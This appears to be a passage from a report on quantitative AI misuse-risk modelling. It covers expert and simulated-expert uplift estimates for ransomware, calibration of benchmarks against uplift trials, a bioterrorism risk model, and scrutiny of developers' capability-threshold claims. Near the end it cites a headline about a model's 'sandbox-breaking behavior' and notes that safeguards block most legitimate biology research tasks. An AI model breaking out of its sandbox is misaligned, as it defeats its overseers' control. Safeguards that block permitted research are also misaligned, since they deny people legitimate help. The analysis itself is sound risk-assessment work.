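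Murray and colleagues also record substantive reasons for the disagreement. Some experts estimating the number of actors thought that skill was not the main barrier to becoming a ransomware criminal. Established operators choose whom to work with, and one used to ask for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought that newcomers could use old ransomware code and work alone, though victims may not take an unknown group's threats seriously. The number of attempts was also uncertain, because AI could automate the most time-consuming technical work but groups might hold back for fear of attracting attention. A higher Cybench or BountyBench score would not settle any of these questions. Evidence about how criminal markets work would probably improve the estimates more than another hacking test.

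The experts' own ranges were not a reliable guide to how uncertain they should have been. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's might be expected to give a wider range. Murray and colleagues tested this by computing, for each expert, the rank correlation between the width of the range and the distance of the best guess from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts were nearly as confident when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed with it, though the group could also have been wrong.

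A few answers look like mistakes. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering it. Another gave the same estimate for a parameter at all five levels of AI ability. In a panel of nine, errors like these can noticeably change an average, so organisers should query odd answers before the final round.

### Simulated experts

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of human experts. They asked it for separate estimates under five professional profiles, such as a malware analyst and a specialist in network defence. A human expert then checked the estimates for implausible values.

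Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared. For probabilities, the simulated experts were within 6 percent of the human experts on average and never more than 15 percent away. For quantities, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70 percent lower. These gaps compound when quantities are multiplied, so two quantities that are each 70 percent lower give a product that is 91 percent lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimates.

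The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did, perhaps only because five profiles of one AI model vary less than nine people do. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less uplift from a model that could solve a harder task, even though that model could, by assumption, solve all the easier ones too.

In two of the nine scenarios, the results implied that the AI of 2025 reduced risk. This was partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, and partly because of the shape of the distributions. In the earlier illustration, the baseline had a best guess of 100 groups and a mean of 140. If a simulated expert repeats the best guess of 100 but gives a narrow, symmetric range around it, the mean falls to 100. Expected harm then drops from $28 million to $20 million, even though nobody has claimed that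 AI deters any attackers. Modellers can avoid this by asking for the change from the baseline instead of a new value with a new range.

Murray and colleagues also report several checks on simulated experts. In one, they asked the simulated experts to estimate uplift for AI models with known results on both Cybench and BountyBench, using each benchmark separately. The two estimates were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. This may be a sign of consistency, as they suggest, but the estimates would also agree if the simulated experts paid little attention to the scores. In another check, the simulated experts' estimates came close to those of one of two groups of human experts, and the later study describes the simulated experts as resembling the more cautious humans. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the human experts may themselves be wrong. For now, simulated estimates seem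 most useful as a first draft that shows which parameters need a human panel.

### How much the score contributes

An expert who thinks a benchmark task is unrelated to the step in question has to base the estimate on something else, most likely a general view of how much AI helps criminals. In the ransomware study, many experts found it hard to draw conclusions from hacking tasks about the step in which the group extracts a payment. One argument was that models that were good at coding used to be good at negotiating too, because all their abilities came from the same broad training. Newer training methods concentrate more on science and programming, so a model's coding ability may now be a weaker sign of its ability to persuade.

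The pilot gives some idea of how much the score affects the estimates. Between the easiest task and the hardest, group B raised its average estimate by 11 percentage points and group A by 43. For the hardest task, the groups' averages were 34 points apart, even though both groups had the same information about the model. Over most of the score's range, the choice of group therefore changed the estimate more than the score did.

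But a harder task didn't always lead the experts to raise their estimates, and at least some of them also considered how relevant each task was to the attack. The third task had taken the fastest human team about three times as long as the second, yet the average estimate hardly changed. One expert explained that the third task was more tedious than creative, and that solving it didn't mean a model could do other, more useful things. In the later study, experts noted that one BountyBench task was more like breaking into a network than some harder tasks were.

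Murray and colleagues accept that benchmarks often fit parameters poorly, but they encourage experts to look beyond the skills a task requires and infer what else a model could do if it could solve that task and everything easier. On this view, general opinions about AI are a necessary part of the estimate. Murray and colleagues also argue that specific numbers let experts find out exactly where they disagree. This is an advantage over phrases such as "significant uplift", but the numbers may still be wrong.

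An opinion about AI that the experts share also affects every parameter at once. If enthusiasm about AI led them to set all six parameters of the running example 20 percent too high, the estimate of expected harm would be about three times what it should be.

A fairly cheap experiment could measure how much the benchmark score contributes to the experts' estimates. The organisers could give one panel the benchmark results and another only the AI model's release date and developer. If the two panels gave similar estimates, the results would have added little. The organisers could also ask both panels to estimate the expected annual harm directly, then compare that figure with the product of their separate parameter estimates. A large gap would suggest that the risk model omits something the experts consider important, or that they hadn't thought through what their separate answers imply.

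Murray and colleagues want to choose different tasks for different parameters and to combine several benchmarks into one underlying measure of ability. Asking experts about every combination of scores would be too much work. With two benchmarks and five levels of each, a parameter needs 25 estimates instead of five, so the ransomware scenario would require 250 answers per expert in each round. The researchers would also include red-teaming, uplift trials and incident reports as more of these become available. In the pilot, they had already concluded that more hacking puzzles of the same kind wouldn't help, and recommended tests closer to the real steps of an attack.

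### Calibrating cheap tests with trials

Uplift trials are the closest available tests for many steps, but they are too slow and expensive to run on every new model. Righetti and METR therefore propose regular trials, perhaps two a year, to check the cheaper tests that developers run on each release. If the trials showed that novices' results rose with benchmark scores, a developer could use a new model's score to predict its uplift without waiting for another trial.

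A single trial can't establish how uplift depends on benchmark scores. Suppose a model scores 40 on a benchmark, a trial finds that it raises success at a step from 25 to 30 percent, and the next model scores 80. Each row of the table fits the trial result exactly and assumes that a model scoring zero gives no uplift.

| How uplift depends on the score | Predicted success with the new model | Expected annual harm |
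|---|---|---|
| It levels off at a score of 40 | 30% | $24 million |
| It rises in proportion to the score | 35% | $28 million |
| It rises with the square of the score | 45% | $36 million |

A modeller can't use Active Site's laboratory trial to choose between the rows. Participants could use several models, so no single benchmark score can be matched to the result, and the trial doesn't provide even one clear point.

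Two trials would give a slope, but a very uncertain one. Suppose each trial tests a different model, with 100 people using it and 100 working without AI. Success rates are around 30 percent, and the gains from AI are 5 and 15 percentage points. The difference between the gains is 10 points, with a margin of error of about 18 points, so the second model might be no better than the first. A single trial with 100 people using each model and 100 using neither would reduce that margin to about 13 points, with 300 people instead of 400.

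Testing the models together also avoids the risk that the recruits, or the ordinary tools available to the control group, will change between trials. If web search improves, for instance, a better model could show a smaller gain in a later trial. Organisers who have to run separate trials should keep the tasks, time limits, training and access conditions the same, and include an older model each time so that the results can be compared with earlier ones.

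The models also need to cover a wide range of scores, including some near the top. A curve based on models that score between 20 and 50 is a poor guide to a model that scores 80, which is the kind developers most need a prediction for. Weaker models are still worth including because they show whether uplift begins gradually or only above a certain score. The benchmark must also be hard enough that the best models don't get every question right, because the curve predicts the same uplift for all models with perfect scores, however much they improve.

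A calibration curve can give good predictions even if the knowledge being tested isn't what helps people, as long as the score rises and falls with whatever does help. The score may stop doing so if a developer removes hazardous knowledge from a model or trains it on questions like those in the benchmark, and the curve then no longer works. A modeller would need a new trial before applying the curve to such models.

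The best way to check a curve is to predict the result of the next trial before it begins. Murray and colleagues hope to check their cyber estimates this way, by registering their risk models' predictions before uplift trials. The wet-lab trial showed why this is worthwhile, because forecasters had expected a much larger gain than was measured. After several such tests, organisers would know which experts tend to be right and could give their estimates more weight.

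Even one trial can correct an expert panel's estimates if the modeller accepts an assumption about the shape of the curve. In the pilot, the average estimates implied a gain of 11 percentage points for a model that could solve the second task and 33 points for one that could solve the hardest. Suppose a trial with a model at the lower level found a gain of only 5 points. A modeller might conclude that the experts had overestimated every gain in the same proportion, and reduce the 33 points to 15. The estimated success rate with the stronger model would then fall from 58 to 40 percent, and the expected harm in the running example from $46 million to $32 million. But the experts' estimate for the stronger model might still be right, and only a trial with that model could test it.

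## Estimating how many actors become capable

A trial result usually enters a risk model as the success rate of a step, but it can also change the number of actors. If a larger share of participants succeeds with AI, a larger share of some real population may now be capable of the attack:

additional capable actors = population × (share capable with AI − share capable without AI)

Suppose 2,000 criminal groups want to carry out the attack in the running example, and 5 percent of them have the skill, which gives the example's 100 groups. If AI raises that share to 7 percent, there are 140 capable groups, and expected harm rises from $20 million to $28 million a year. A trial could help estimate the two percentages, but the total number of groups has to come from another source. The calculation assumes that the 40 new groups attack and succeed as often as the original 100.

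A success rate of 7 percent can mean that 7 groups in 100 always succeed, or that every group has a 7 percent chance of success on each try. If each group tries once, both give the same number of successes on average. If each group makes ten independent tries, 7 percent of groups succeed at least once in the first case and 52 percent in the second. Either way, using the trial both to count capable groups and to raise the success rate of the same step would count one improvement twice.

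Published models often start from a much broader population, such as everyone with a science degree. Almost none of these people want to carry out an attack, and the authorities or practical obstacles would stop some of those who do. The modeller therefore has to multiply the population by the share who want to attack and by the chance that they aren't stopped, and capability tests don't measure either factor.

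### Righetti's model of bioterrorism

The most detailed public example is Righetti's 2025 model, published by GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI policy. It covers attacks with an engineered virus by one to five people who take no orders from a state or terrorist organisation. An outbreak counts as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The model calculates expected annual deaths by multiplying six parameters, A × L × O × R × E × D.

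| Parameter | Meaning | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | People with the education and money to try | Graduation and wealth statistics |
| L | Share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory | Specialists' opinions, forecasts |
| O | Share of those who would also overcome obstacles outside the laboratory, including detection | Records of other plots, forecasts |
| R | Share of those who would try in a given year | Past incidents, other rare violence |
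| E | Chance that a release causes an epidemic | Mostly private conversations with specialists |
| D | Deaths if it does | Natural epidemics |

Righetti estimates the first four parameters separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" below), and everyone else. To estimate the number of science graduates, for instance, he starts with the 435,000 people who earn such a degree in the United States each year. He multiplies this by 25 to include earlier years, by 0.6 for the share who could afford the equipment, and by 3.5 to extend the figure to the world. The result is about 23 million, which he rounds to 20 million.

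An uplift trial would inform L, which specialists disagree strongly about. Some specialists he interviewed thought even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle with an unfamiliar virus, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources. He settled on estimates of 20 percent for the biologists and 1 percent for science graduates, with a 90 percent range of 0.1 to 4 percent for the graduates.

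He then imagines a trial in which AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a known virus within three months from 1 to 11 percent. The table shows his rounded inputs before and after that result, and their products.

| | Biologists with doctorates | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success (L) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
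| Success outside the laboratory (O) | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Capable people (A × L × O) | 20,100 → 40,200 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 52,000 → 520,000 |
| Would try each year, per million (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Expected attacks per year | 0.0060 → 0.0121 | 0.0016 → 0.0343 | 0.0005 → 0.0104 |

The change raises the total from 0.0081 attacks a year, or about one every 120 years, to 0.0568, or about one every 18 years. Each attack has a 20 percent chance of causing an epidemic, so the annual probability of an epidemic rises from 0.16 percent to 1.14 percent. The published figures, from a simulation, are 0.15 and 1.05 percent.

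In a second test in the scenario, AI helps science graduates write attack plans that judges rate 7 out of 9 on the scale from RAND's planning exercise. Righetti changes none of the numbers above in response, not even O, which better plans ought to raise. His 26 percent describes graduates who succeeded in the laboratory without AI, who are probably unusually able. The larger group who succeed with AI would be less able on average, and he judges that the better plans roughly make up for this.

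### How much of the increase comes from the trial

The trial result changes one number, the 1 percent for science graduates. The scenario also raises laboratory success in the other two groups and intent in two groups, and these further increases are Righetti's judgement. He reasons that an AI model that could teach science graduates would probably help other people too, and that more people might try once they knew their chances had improved. Making the changes one at a time shows how much each contributes.

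| Inputs changed | Capable people | Annual probability of an epidemic | Share of the full increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 124,000 | 0.16% | 0% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success | 644,000 | 0.47% | 32% |
| Laboratory success in all three groups | 1.13 million | 0.69% | 54% |
| Laboratory success and intent | 1.13 million | 1.14% | 100% |

With intent held at its baseline, the probability rises to 0.69 percent, so about 46 percent of the increase comes from the assumption that more people would try. About a third follows from the trial result alone. Because the parameters multiply, these shares depend on the order in which the changes are made. If intent doubled in the two groups but nobody became more capable, the probability would rise by only 0.04 percentage points. Higher intent has a larger effect in the scenario because it applies to about a million capable people.

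Letting intent rise is reasonable, since an attack that is more likely to work should appeal to more people. But no measurement supports a doubling, and reporting only the final 1 percent makes the trial seem about three times as informative as it is. Publishing the result with and without the change in intent would avoid this.

The baseline value of intent is a larger problem. Righetti compared several kinds of rare violence to estimate it. Past attempts to get chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons suggested about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year, while attempts to assassinate US presidents suggested about 0.1. Forecasts in a survey ranged from 0.01 to 100. If intent varies across his 90 percent range of 0.003 to 0.3 and nothing else changes, the same ten-point trial result adds between 0.03 and 3.1 percentage points to the annual probability of an epidemic.

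Public records may also miss many attempts. The United States has had about eight known incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly one every three years, yet some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. Intelligence agencies may be able to narrow the range with private information, but more tests of AI models would not narrow it.

### Whether three months in a trial match three months of effort

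Entering the full ten points also assumes that the trial lasts as long as attackers would. The trial in the scenario gives people three months, but L is an average over everyone who would put in at least one month, and many of them would stop before three. Righetti's appendix models persistence with a simple rule:

share still trying after *t* months = *t*⁻¹

Half of the actors who put in one month are still trying after two, a third after three and a twelfth after a year. These shares follow a power law with an exponent of −1. The exponent is uncertain and ranges from −1.55 to −0.5, so the share lasting three months could be from 18 to 58 percent.

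Suppose people who give up before three months gain nothing from AI, and everyone who lasts that long gains the full ten points. L then rises by 3.3 points, to 4.3 percent, and the annual probability of an epidemic rises to 0.27 percent instead of 0.47 percent. This estimate may be too low, because AI could also help people who would otherwise quit early, by helping them finish sooner or by letting them see enough progress to keep going. A trial could help settle the question by reporting how many people had succeeded after each week.

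Persistence also affects who is dangerous without AI. In the survey, the median estimate of a science graduate's chance of success was 0.8 percent after three months of effort, 3.5 percent after six and 7 percent after twelve. From these answers and the survey's estimates of persistence, Righetti calculates that people who put in at least six months account for 85 percent of successes. An AI model that helped only these people would not help most of the people who try, so a large rise in L requires help that works within the first few months.

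### Rounded inputs and simulated medians

The rounded inputs give results close to the published probabilities but not to the published numbers of capable people. They give 124,000 people before the change and 1.13 million after it, while the simulation's medians are 89,000 and 981,000. Part of the first gap arises because the summary table lists laboratory success for "everyone else" as 0.1 percent, while the detailed estimate is 0.05 percent. Using 0.05 percent reduces the baseline count to 98,000. The rest probably arises because the simulation draws each input from a wide, lopsided distribution, so its median need not equal the product of the central values.

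A mislabelled row could cause a much larger error. The summary tables describe O as the share who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", but the section that derives O's values shows that they are success rates. A reader who took the label literally would calculate a baseline of 306,000 capable people.

The difference between medians and averages matters most for deaths. Righetti's published estimate rises from 2,000 to 14,000 deaths a year, and he values the additional 12,000 at about $100 billion. Multiplying the rounded probabilities by the 2.5 million deaths he assumes per epidemic gives about 4,000 and 28,000, twice the published figures. He calls the published figures expected deaths, but they are medians of the simulated results. An expected value is an average, and a small chance of a very large number raises an average far above the median. For the scenario, the 90 percent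 range runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. If the results roughly follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, the average is about four times the median in both cases, and expected deaths would rise by nearer 50,000 a year than 12,000. That figure depends heavily on the most extreme simulated outcomes, which are also the least certain, so a modeller should report both the median and the average.

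Eleven reviewers (six specialists and five forecasters with strong records) made their own estimates after reading a draft. Their median probability of an epidemic rose from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. This is close to Righetti's result, but the reviewers had already seen his numbers and reasoning, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eleven independent estimates would be. The specialists' median estimate of how many people would be capable rose from 75,000 to 350,000, less than fivefold, compared with his elevenfold increase. Three reviewers declined to raise their estimates of intent, and one of them called doing so "too speculative".

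### The baseline after the wet-lab trial

When Righetti wrote, he knew of no public study of how well non-experts perform such laboratory work. In Active Site's trial, 5 of the 76 participants without AI completed the core sequence, a rate of 6.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 2 to 15 percent). This is higher than Righetti's baseline of 1 percent for science graduates and above the top of his range. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference from his baseline, since five or more of 76 people would succeed in only about one in 975 trials if the true rate were 1 percent.

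The 1 percent and 6.6 percent figures describe different things. Replacing the first with the second would raise the baseline number of capable science graduates from 52,000 to 343,000, and the annual probability of an epidemic from 0.16 to 0.34 percent.

| | Model's 1% | Trial's 6.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Science graduates worldwide who can afford the equipment | Volunteers, mostly undergraduates, half of them from biological fields |
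| What counts as success | Making a complete, working virus | Completing three separate tasks with safe materials |
| Effort | At least one month, with many giving up early | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with pay |
| Equipment | Supplied | Supplied |

The trial's figure can be used despite the difference in equipment, because L also assumes a working laboratory and O covers the difficulty of setting one up. The other three differences matter, and most of them probably make 6.6 percent too high for the model. If science graduates in general succeed half as often as the volunteers, half of those who complete the separate tasks could combine them into one project, and half of all attackers would put in as much effort as the participants did, the rate falls to 0.066 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.8 percent, close to the original assumption. These discounts are invented, and the last leaves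 out attackers who would keep going for a year, but they show that the trial and the 1 percent baseline could both be right.

The trial is still a reason to revisit the baseline. The survey's median of 0.8 percent after three months is perhaps the closest comparison, and the trial's participants did about eight times as well in less time, though on easier work. Three kinds of evidence would justify a specific new value: results for a broad sample of science graduates, a task that joins the stages into one project, and success rates for people who work for different lengths of time. Until that evidence is available, a modeller could raise the upper end of the range to include 6.6 percent and leave the central estimate near the bottom of the range.

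A higher baseline raises the total risk without raising the part due to AI. If AI adds ten percentage points for science graduates, it adds 0.31 points to the annual probability of an epidemic whether the baseline is 1 or 6.6 percent. But the relative increase is larger from the lower baseline, where the total almost triples to 0.47 percent, than from the higher one, where it nearly doubles to 0.65 percent. Two reports could therefore describe the same uplift as "triples the risk" and "doubles the risk" because they assume different baselines for people without AI.

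The trial found no such gain for the AI of mid-2025. Its pooled risk ratio for the core sequence, 1.32, would raise a baseline of 6.6 percent to 8.7 percent and the probability of an epidemic from 0.34 to 0.40 percent. The ratio for a typical single task, 1.42, would raise them to 9.4 percent and 0.42 percent. Righetti's scenario describes what would follow if a future trial found a much larger effect.

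### A threshold for computer worms

GovAI has used a similar approach for cyber attacks. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* considers self-spreading programs that destroy data, like WannaCry and NotPetya, and divides the risk into attackers' capability, their willingness and the resulting damage. It identifies the main bottleneck as developing "elite exploits", which can take control of widely used software remotely without any action by the victim. Its threshold for concern is an AI model that enables a quarter of moderately skilled actors to develop such exploits, at which point the additional damage would plausibly run to billions of dollars a year.

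The report bases this partly on a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and forecasters. When respondents assumed the capability was widely available, their median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which release policies and safeguards would reduce the risk most.

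Both risk models include the share of a population that gains an ability, but their populations differ in a way that affects what evidence is needed. Science graduates are easy to count and hardly any of them want to start an epidemic, while moderately skilled hackers are harder to count and many more of them may already be willing to attack someone. If a quarter of such hackers gain the ability, a population of 400 produces 100 new capable actors and a population of 4,000 produces 1,000. The capability threshold is the same in both cases, so a developer who knows only that an AI model has crossed it can't tell how many attackers to expect.

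An uplift trial with moderately skilled hackers would test the threshold most directly, but an agentic task could also provide strong evidence. If an AI can develop such an exploit alone from simple instructions, people with access to it hardly need the skill, and the share who become capable could be far more than a quarter. In the bioterrorism model, somebody still has to do the laboratory work, so an AI's success by itself is much weaker evidence of how many people would become capable.

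The number of capable actors also matters less once several of them attack. When one worm exploits a flaw, software companies and their customers rush to fix it, so the next attacker with the same exploit finds fewer targets. Multiplying the damage of one worm by the number of capable actors would overstate the total unless each had a different exploit. This hardly affects the bioterrorism model because so few attacks are expected each year.

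### Help for experts and help for novices

In Righetti's scenario, most of the added risk comes from people without advanced training. Some biosecurity specialists object that help for experts matters more. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so they should benefit from a better AI model before novices do. If so, a trial in which novices succeed would be a late warning. Past attackers also had training. The main suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters was an anthrax researcher, and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons, had members with graduate degrees. The cult had more than five members, so it falls outside this risk model.

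Novices far outnumber experts, but their share of the risk also depends on how much AI narrows the gap in skill. The model has about 133 science graduates for every biologist with a doctorate. At baseline, each biologist is 20 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, 2.6 times as likely to succeed outside it and 10 times as likely to try. These advantages multiply to about 515, which more than offsets the difference in numbers, so the biologists account for 74 percent of the baseline risk. In the AI scenario, their share falls to 21 percent.

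A better reply is that experts have less room to improve. If AI raised the biologists' laboratory success from 20 to 100 percent and changed nothing else, the annual probability of an epidemic would rise from 0.16 to 0.64 percent, the most this route allows. If it did the same for science graduates, the probability would exceed 3 percent. Experts' room to improve depends on their baseline. Righetti cites an assessment that already gives highly skilled individuals a 55 to 75 percent chance, which would leave AI little to add. His own figure of 20 percent leaves room for a fivefold increase, so on his numbers help for experts is far from negligible.

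The history of past attackers is weaker evidence than it seems. If these attacks required training, the attackers would have been trained, and that could change if AI removed the requirement. History does suggest that some trained people have the intent to attack, which is why Righetti gives biologists the highest rate.

Counting capable people also misses the possibility that AI could help experts do more damage without increasing the number who could attack. A further scenario in Righetti's model assumes that AI also helps identify more dangerous viruses. The number of capable people stays at 981,000, but the chance that an attack causes an epidemic rises from 20 to 30 percent, and the deaths per epidemic rise from 2.5 million to 10 million. His estimate of annual deaths rises from 14,000 to 52,000. A trial with novices working on a known virus would provide no evidence about this kind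 of help.

The two positions partly address different decisions. A developer who wants an early warning should test skilled users, because their gains may appear first. An analyst estimating how many more people could attack needs results for each skill group, including people in the middle, such as biology graduates who lack one specific technique. These people far outnumber specialists, and one piece of good advice might be enough to get them past that obstacle.

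There is little evidence on skilled users. Anthropic's expert panels and planning exercise relied on judgement, its protocol test ended with a written protocol, and almost everyone in Active Site's trial was a beginner. None of these studies measured whether trained biologists do better laboratory work with AI.

Trained people are harder to study because their skill varies so much. A recent graduate and a virologist with 20 years of practice are both experts, and a small trial could easily put more of the strongest people in one group. Researchers could instead have each expert do two tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order, and compare each person's two results. The tasks would have to be equally hard, and different enough that doing the first doesn't help with the second.

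Many experts would probably finish both tasks, so the main result would be the time saved. This result reveals little about how many experts are capable, but the time saved can still change the risk. If AI cuts an expert's project from ten months to six, the share who last long enough to finish rises from 10 to 17 percent under Righetti's rule for persistence.

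## Checking the risk claims in developers' reports

Most people encounter capability evidence in a developer's report on a new AI model, where it supports a claim that the model has or hasn't crossed some threshold. The threshold usually describes one parameter of a risk model in words. Readers who identify that parameter can then ask whether the developer's tests measure it.

### Reading a threshold as a parameter

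The wording in the table comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and from OpenAI's post on its preparations for releasing GPT-6 Astra. Both models came out in September 2026.

| Threshold | Central wording | Parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's CB-1, on known chemical and biological weapons | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | Actor threshold, and so the number of capable actors |
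| Anthropic's CB-2, on novel weapons | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | Actor threshold for well-funded teams without a leading specialist |
| Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research | "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which Anthropic checks for as a doubling | Time that research takes |
| OpenAI's Critical level for cyber attacks | exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened systems "without human intervention" | Per-step success of the AI system alone |

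A model also reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. This criterion describes end-to-end success. CB-1 covers every step from making or obtaining a weapon to using it, so a test of one step is only partial evidence.

None of these thresholds includes how many people want to attack or how often they would try, and most contain no number. In Righetti's model, raising science graduates' laboratory success rate from 1 to 2 percent would add about 0.03 percentage points to the annual probability of an epidemic, while raising it from 1 to 11 percent would add about 0.31 points. Anthropic could reasonably call either increase in laboratory success significant help.

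Rewording a threshold can also change which parameter a risk claim is about. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" threat actors. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that its models may give such actors significant uplift but do not meet the reworded threshold.

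Suppose 40 well-funded teams want to develop a novel weapon, but only four have the specialist they need, and each of those four has a 10 percent chance of success. A model that raises this chance to 20 percent doubles the expected number of successes, from 0.4 to 0.8. It helps those four teams a great deal but doesn't substitute for a specialist, so it could cross the old threshold and not the new one. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new wording considers only substitution for scarce expertise and excludes other ways of helping. However, specialists can test the narrower wording more easily, since the old phrase "significantly help" has no obvious lower limit. Anyone comparing two of Anthropic's reports needs to check that "not crossed" refers to the same threshold in both.

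### When "capable" is a precaution

Anthropic used three automated tests to assess Mythos 5.1 against CB-1. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. On the Virology Capabilities Test it scored 0.58, far above the experts' average. On a DNA design test, it met every criterion for only 1 of 10 targets, well short of Anthropic's lowest level of concern. Anthropic plans to drop the DNA test because it doubts that good scores mean the designs would work.

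All three tests measured the model alone, so applying their results to CB-1 requires assuming that people with basic training could act on the model's answers. The virology test could hardly have changed the decision, because a model from December 2024 had already scored above the experts' average.

Anthropic is suitably cautious in its detailed conclusion. It writes that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold, that nobody can be fully confident either way, and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having CB-1 capabilities. But in the executive summary of the same document, it writes "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities". Someone who reads only the summary would mistake a precaution for a finding. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, is better worded, with "we treat Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities".

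Weak evidence can justify a precaution because the developer only has to compare the cost of safeguards with the harm they might prevent. In the running example, a model that raises the middle step to 0.35 adds $8 million a year in expected harm, and strong safeguards prevent $7.6 million of it. If the safeguards cost $1 million a year, they are worth having if the chance that the model helps this much is more than 13 percent.

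A risk modeller can't treat the same decision as a measurement. If the model has a 15 percent chance of adding $8 million and otherwise adds nothing, the expected addition without safeguards is $1.2 million. A modeller who took "treated as capable" to mean that the middle step is now 0.35 would enter the full $8 million.

Precautions also hinder legitimate work, which is a reason to replace them with measurements eventually. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the safeguards on the public version of Anthropic's newest model block most biology research tasks, and nearly everyone who wants help with such research presumably means no harm.

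Other decisions have followed the same pattern. According to a summary of its *System card* for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could not rule out in 2025 that the model gave the uplift described in one of the company's earlier thresholds, and released the model with the safeguards for that threshold. In August 2026, based on test results and experts' assessments, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra. That gave OpenAI reason to tighten its controls at once, but a modeller could not yet have concluded that Astra met the threshold.

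### A claim that the evidence supports

A few weeks later, OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a positive finding. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level.

Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes part of the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures how well a model can build exploits for known flaws. Because material about known flaws may be in a model's training data, OpenAI also built a private test from serious, recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

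The two discoveries are strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws. They could not have come from memory, because the flaws were previously unknown, and one genuine case is enough to show that a model *can* do something, provided that nobody guided the model to it. The full threshold is broader. It requires exploits of all severity levels in "many" hardened systems, and two flaws are too few to meet it. Astra's later success on AISI's Zero Energy range, which had no security team, is evidence about the alternative condition, which concerns whole attacks, and makes the overall classification more convincing.

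A risk model also needs a success rate. If Astra found its two flaws while examining 20 systems, its success rate was 10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 to 32 percent. If it examined 200 systems, the rate was 1 percent, with an interval from 0.1 to 3.6 percent. A modeller who assumed that no AI system could complete this step alone should now drop that assumption, but cannot choose a new value without knowing how many systems were examined and how many hours were spent on each.

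### Claims that a model falls short

Showing that a model *can't* do something is much harder than showing that it can, because a failed test may reflect a poor test or too little effort. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that its internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of development that it can attribute to AI. This claim also depends on an estimate of how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe.

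The fullest account of the evidence is in the report on Mythos 5.1, which is about as capable at AI research as Opus 5.5. Anthropic gives most weight to its staff's daily use of the model, and the model didn't seem close to replacing them. Its position on a combined index of benchmarks also followed the trend of other recent models. In CoBench, Anthropic's own test, a model diagnoses faults that the company's engineers once had to solve. Mythos 5.1 scored below 85 percent, the minimum Anthropic would expect from a model able to replace its researchers. But this evidence is about whether a model can replace researchers, and a model could double the pace of research without replacing anyone.

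The most relevant evidence is a set of internal measures of acceleration, many of which Anthropic omits from its public reports. Anthropic says these measures lag, so a very recent change would be hard to detect with them. They are therefore better evidence about the months before a model's release than about what will happen once everyone at the company is using it.

Staff surveys don't settle the question either. Employees using the earlier Mythos Preview reported that it made them about four times as productive on average, while Anthropic estimated that overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. By Amdahl's law, both can be true if the work that sped up had taken less than two thirds of research time. METR suspected that the employees' estimates were too high. METR's November estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks doesn't rule out a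 doubling, but factors other than AI assistance, such as more computing power, may have caused part of that speed-up.

Anthropic adds that external testing of Opus 5.5 "produced findings consistent with this determination". The tester, METR (2026), had access to the model for 10 business days and gave it five tasks. METR says its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". "Consistent" here means that METR found nothing to contradict Anthropic, which is useful but falls well short of confirmation.

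A conclusion can also be right even when the published argument for it is weak. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 claim that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the claim, but said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Later evidence persuaded it, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

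### What a reader needs to see

*STREAM (ChemBio)* offers a checklist for judging such reports, drawn up in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It covers how clearly a developer reports a test, so a report can do well on the checklist and still describe a weak test. The checklist is for benchmarks, but most of its questions also suit experiments with people.

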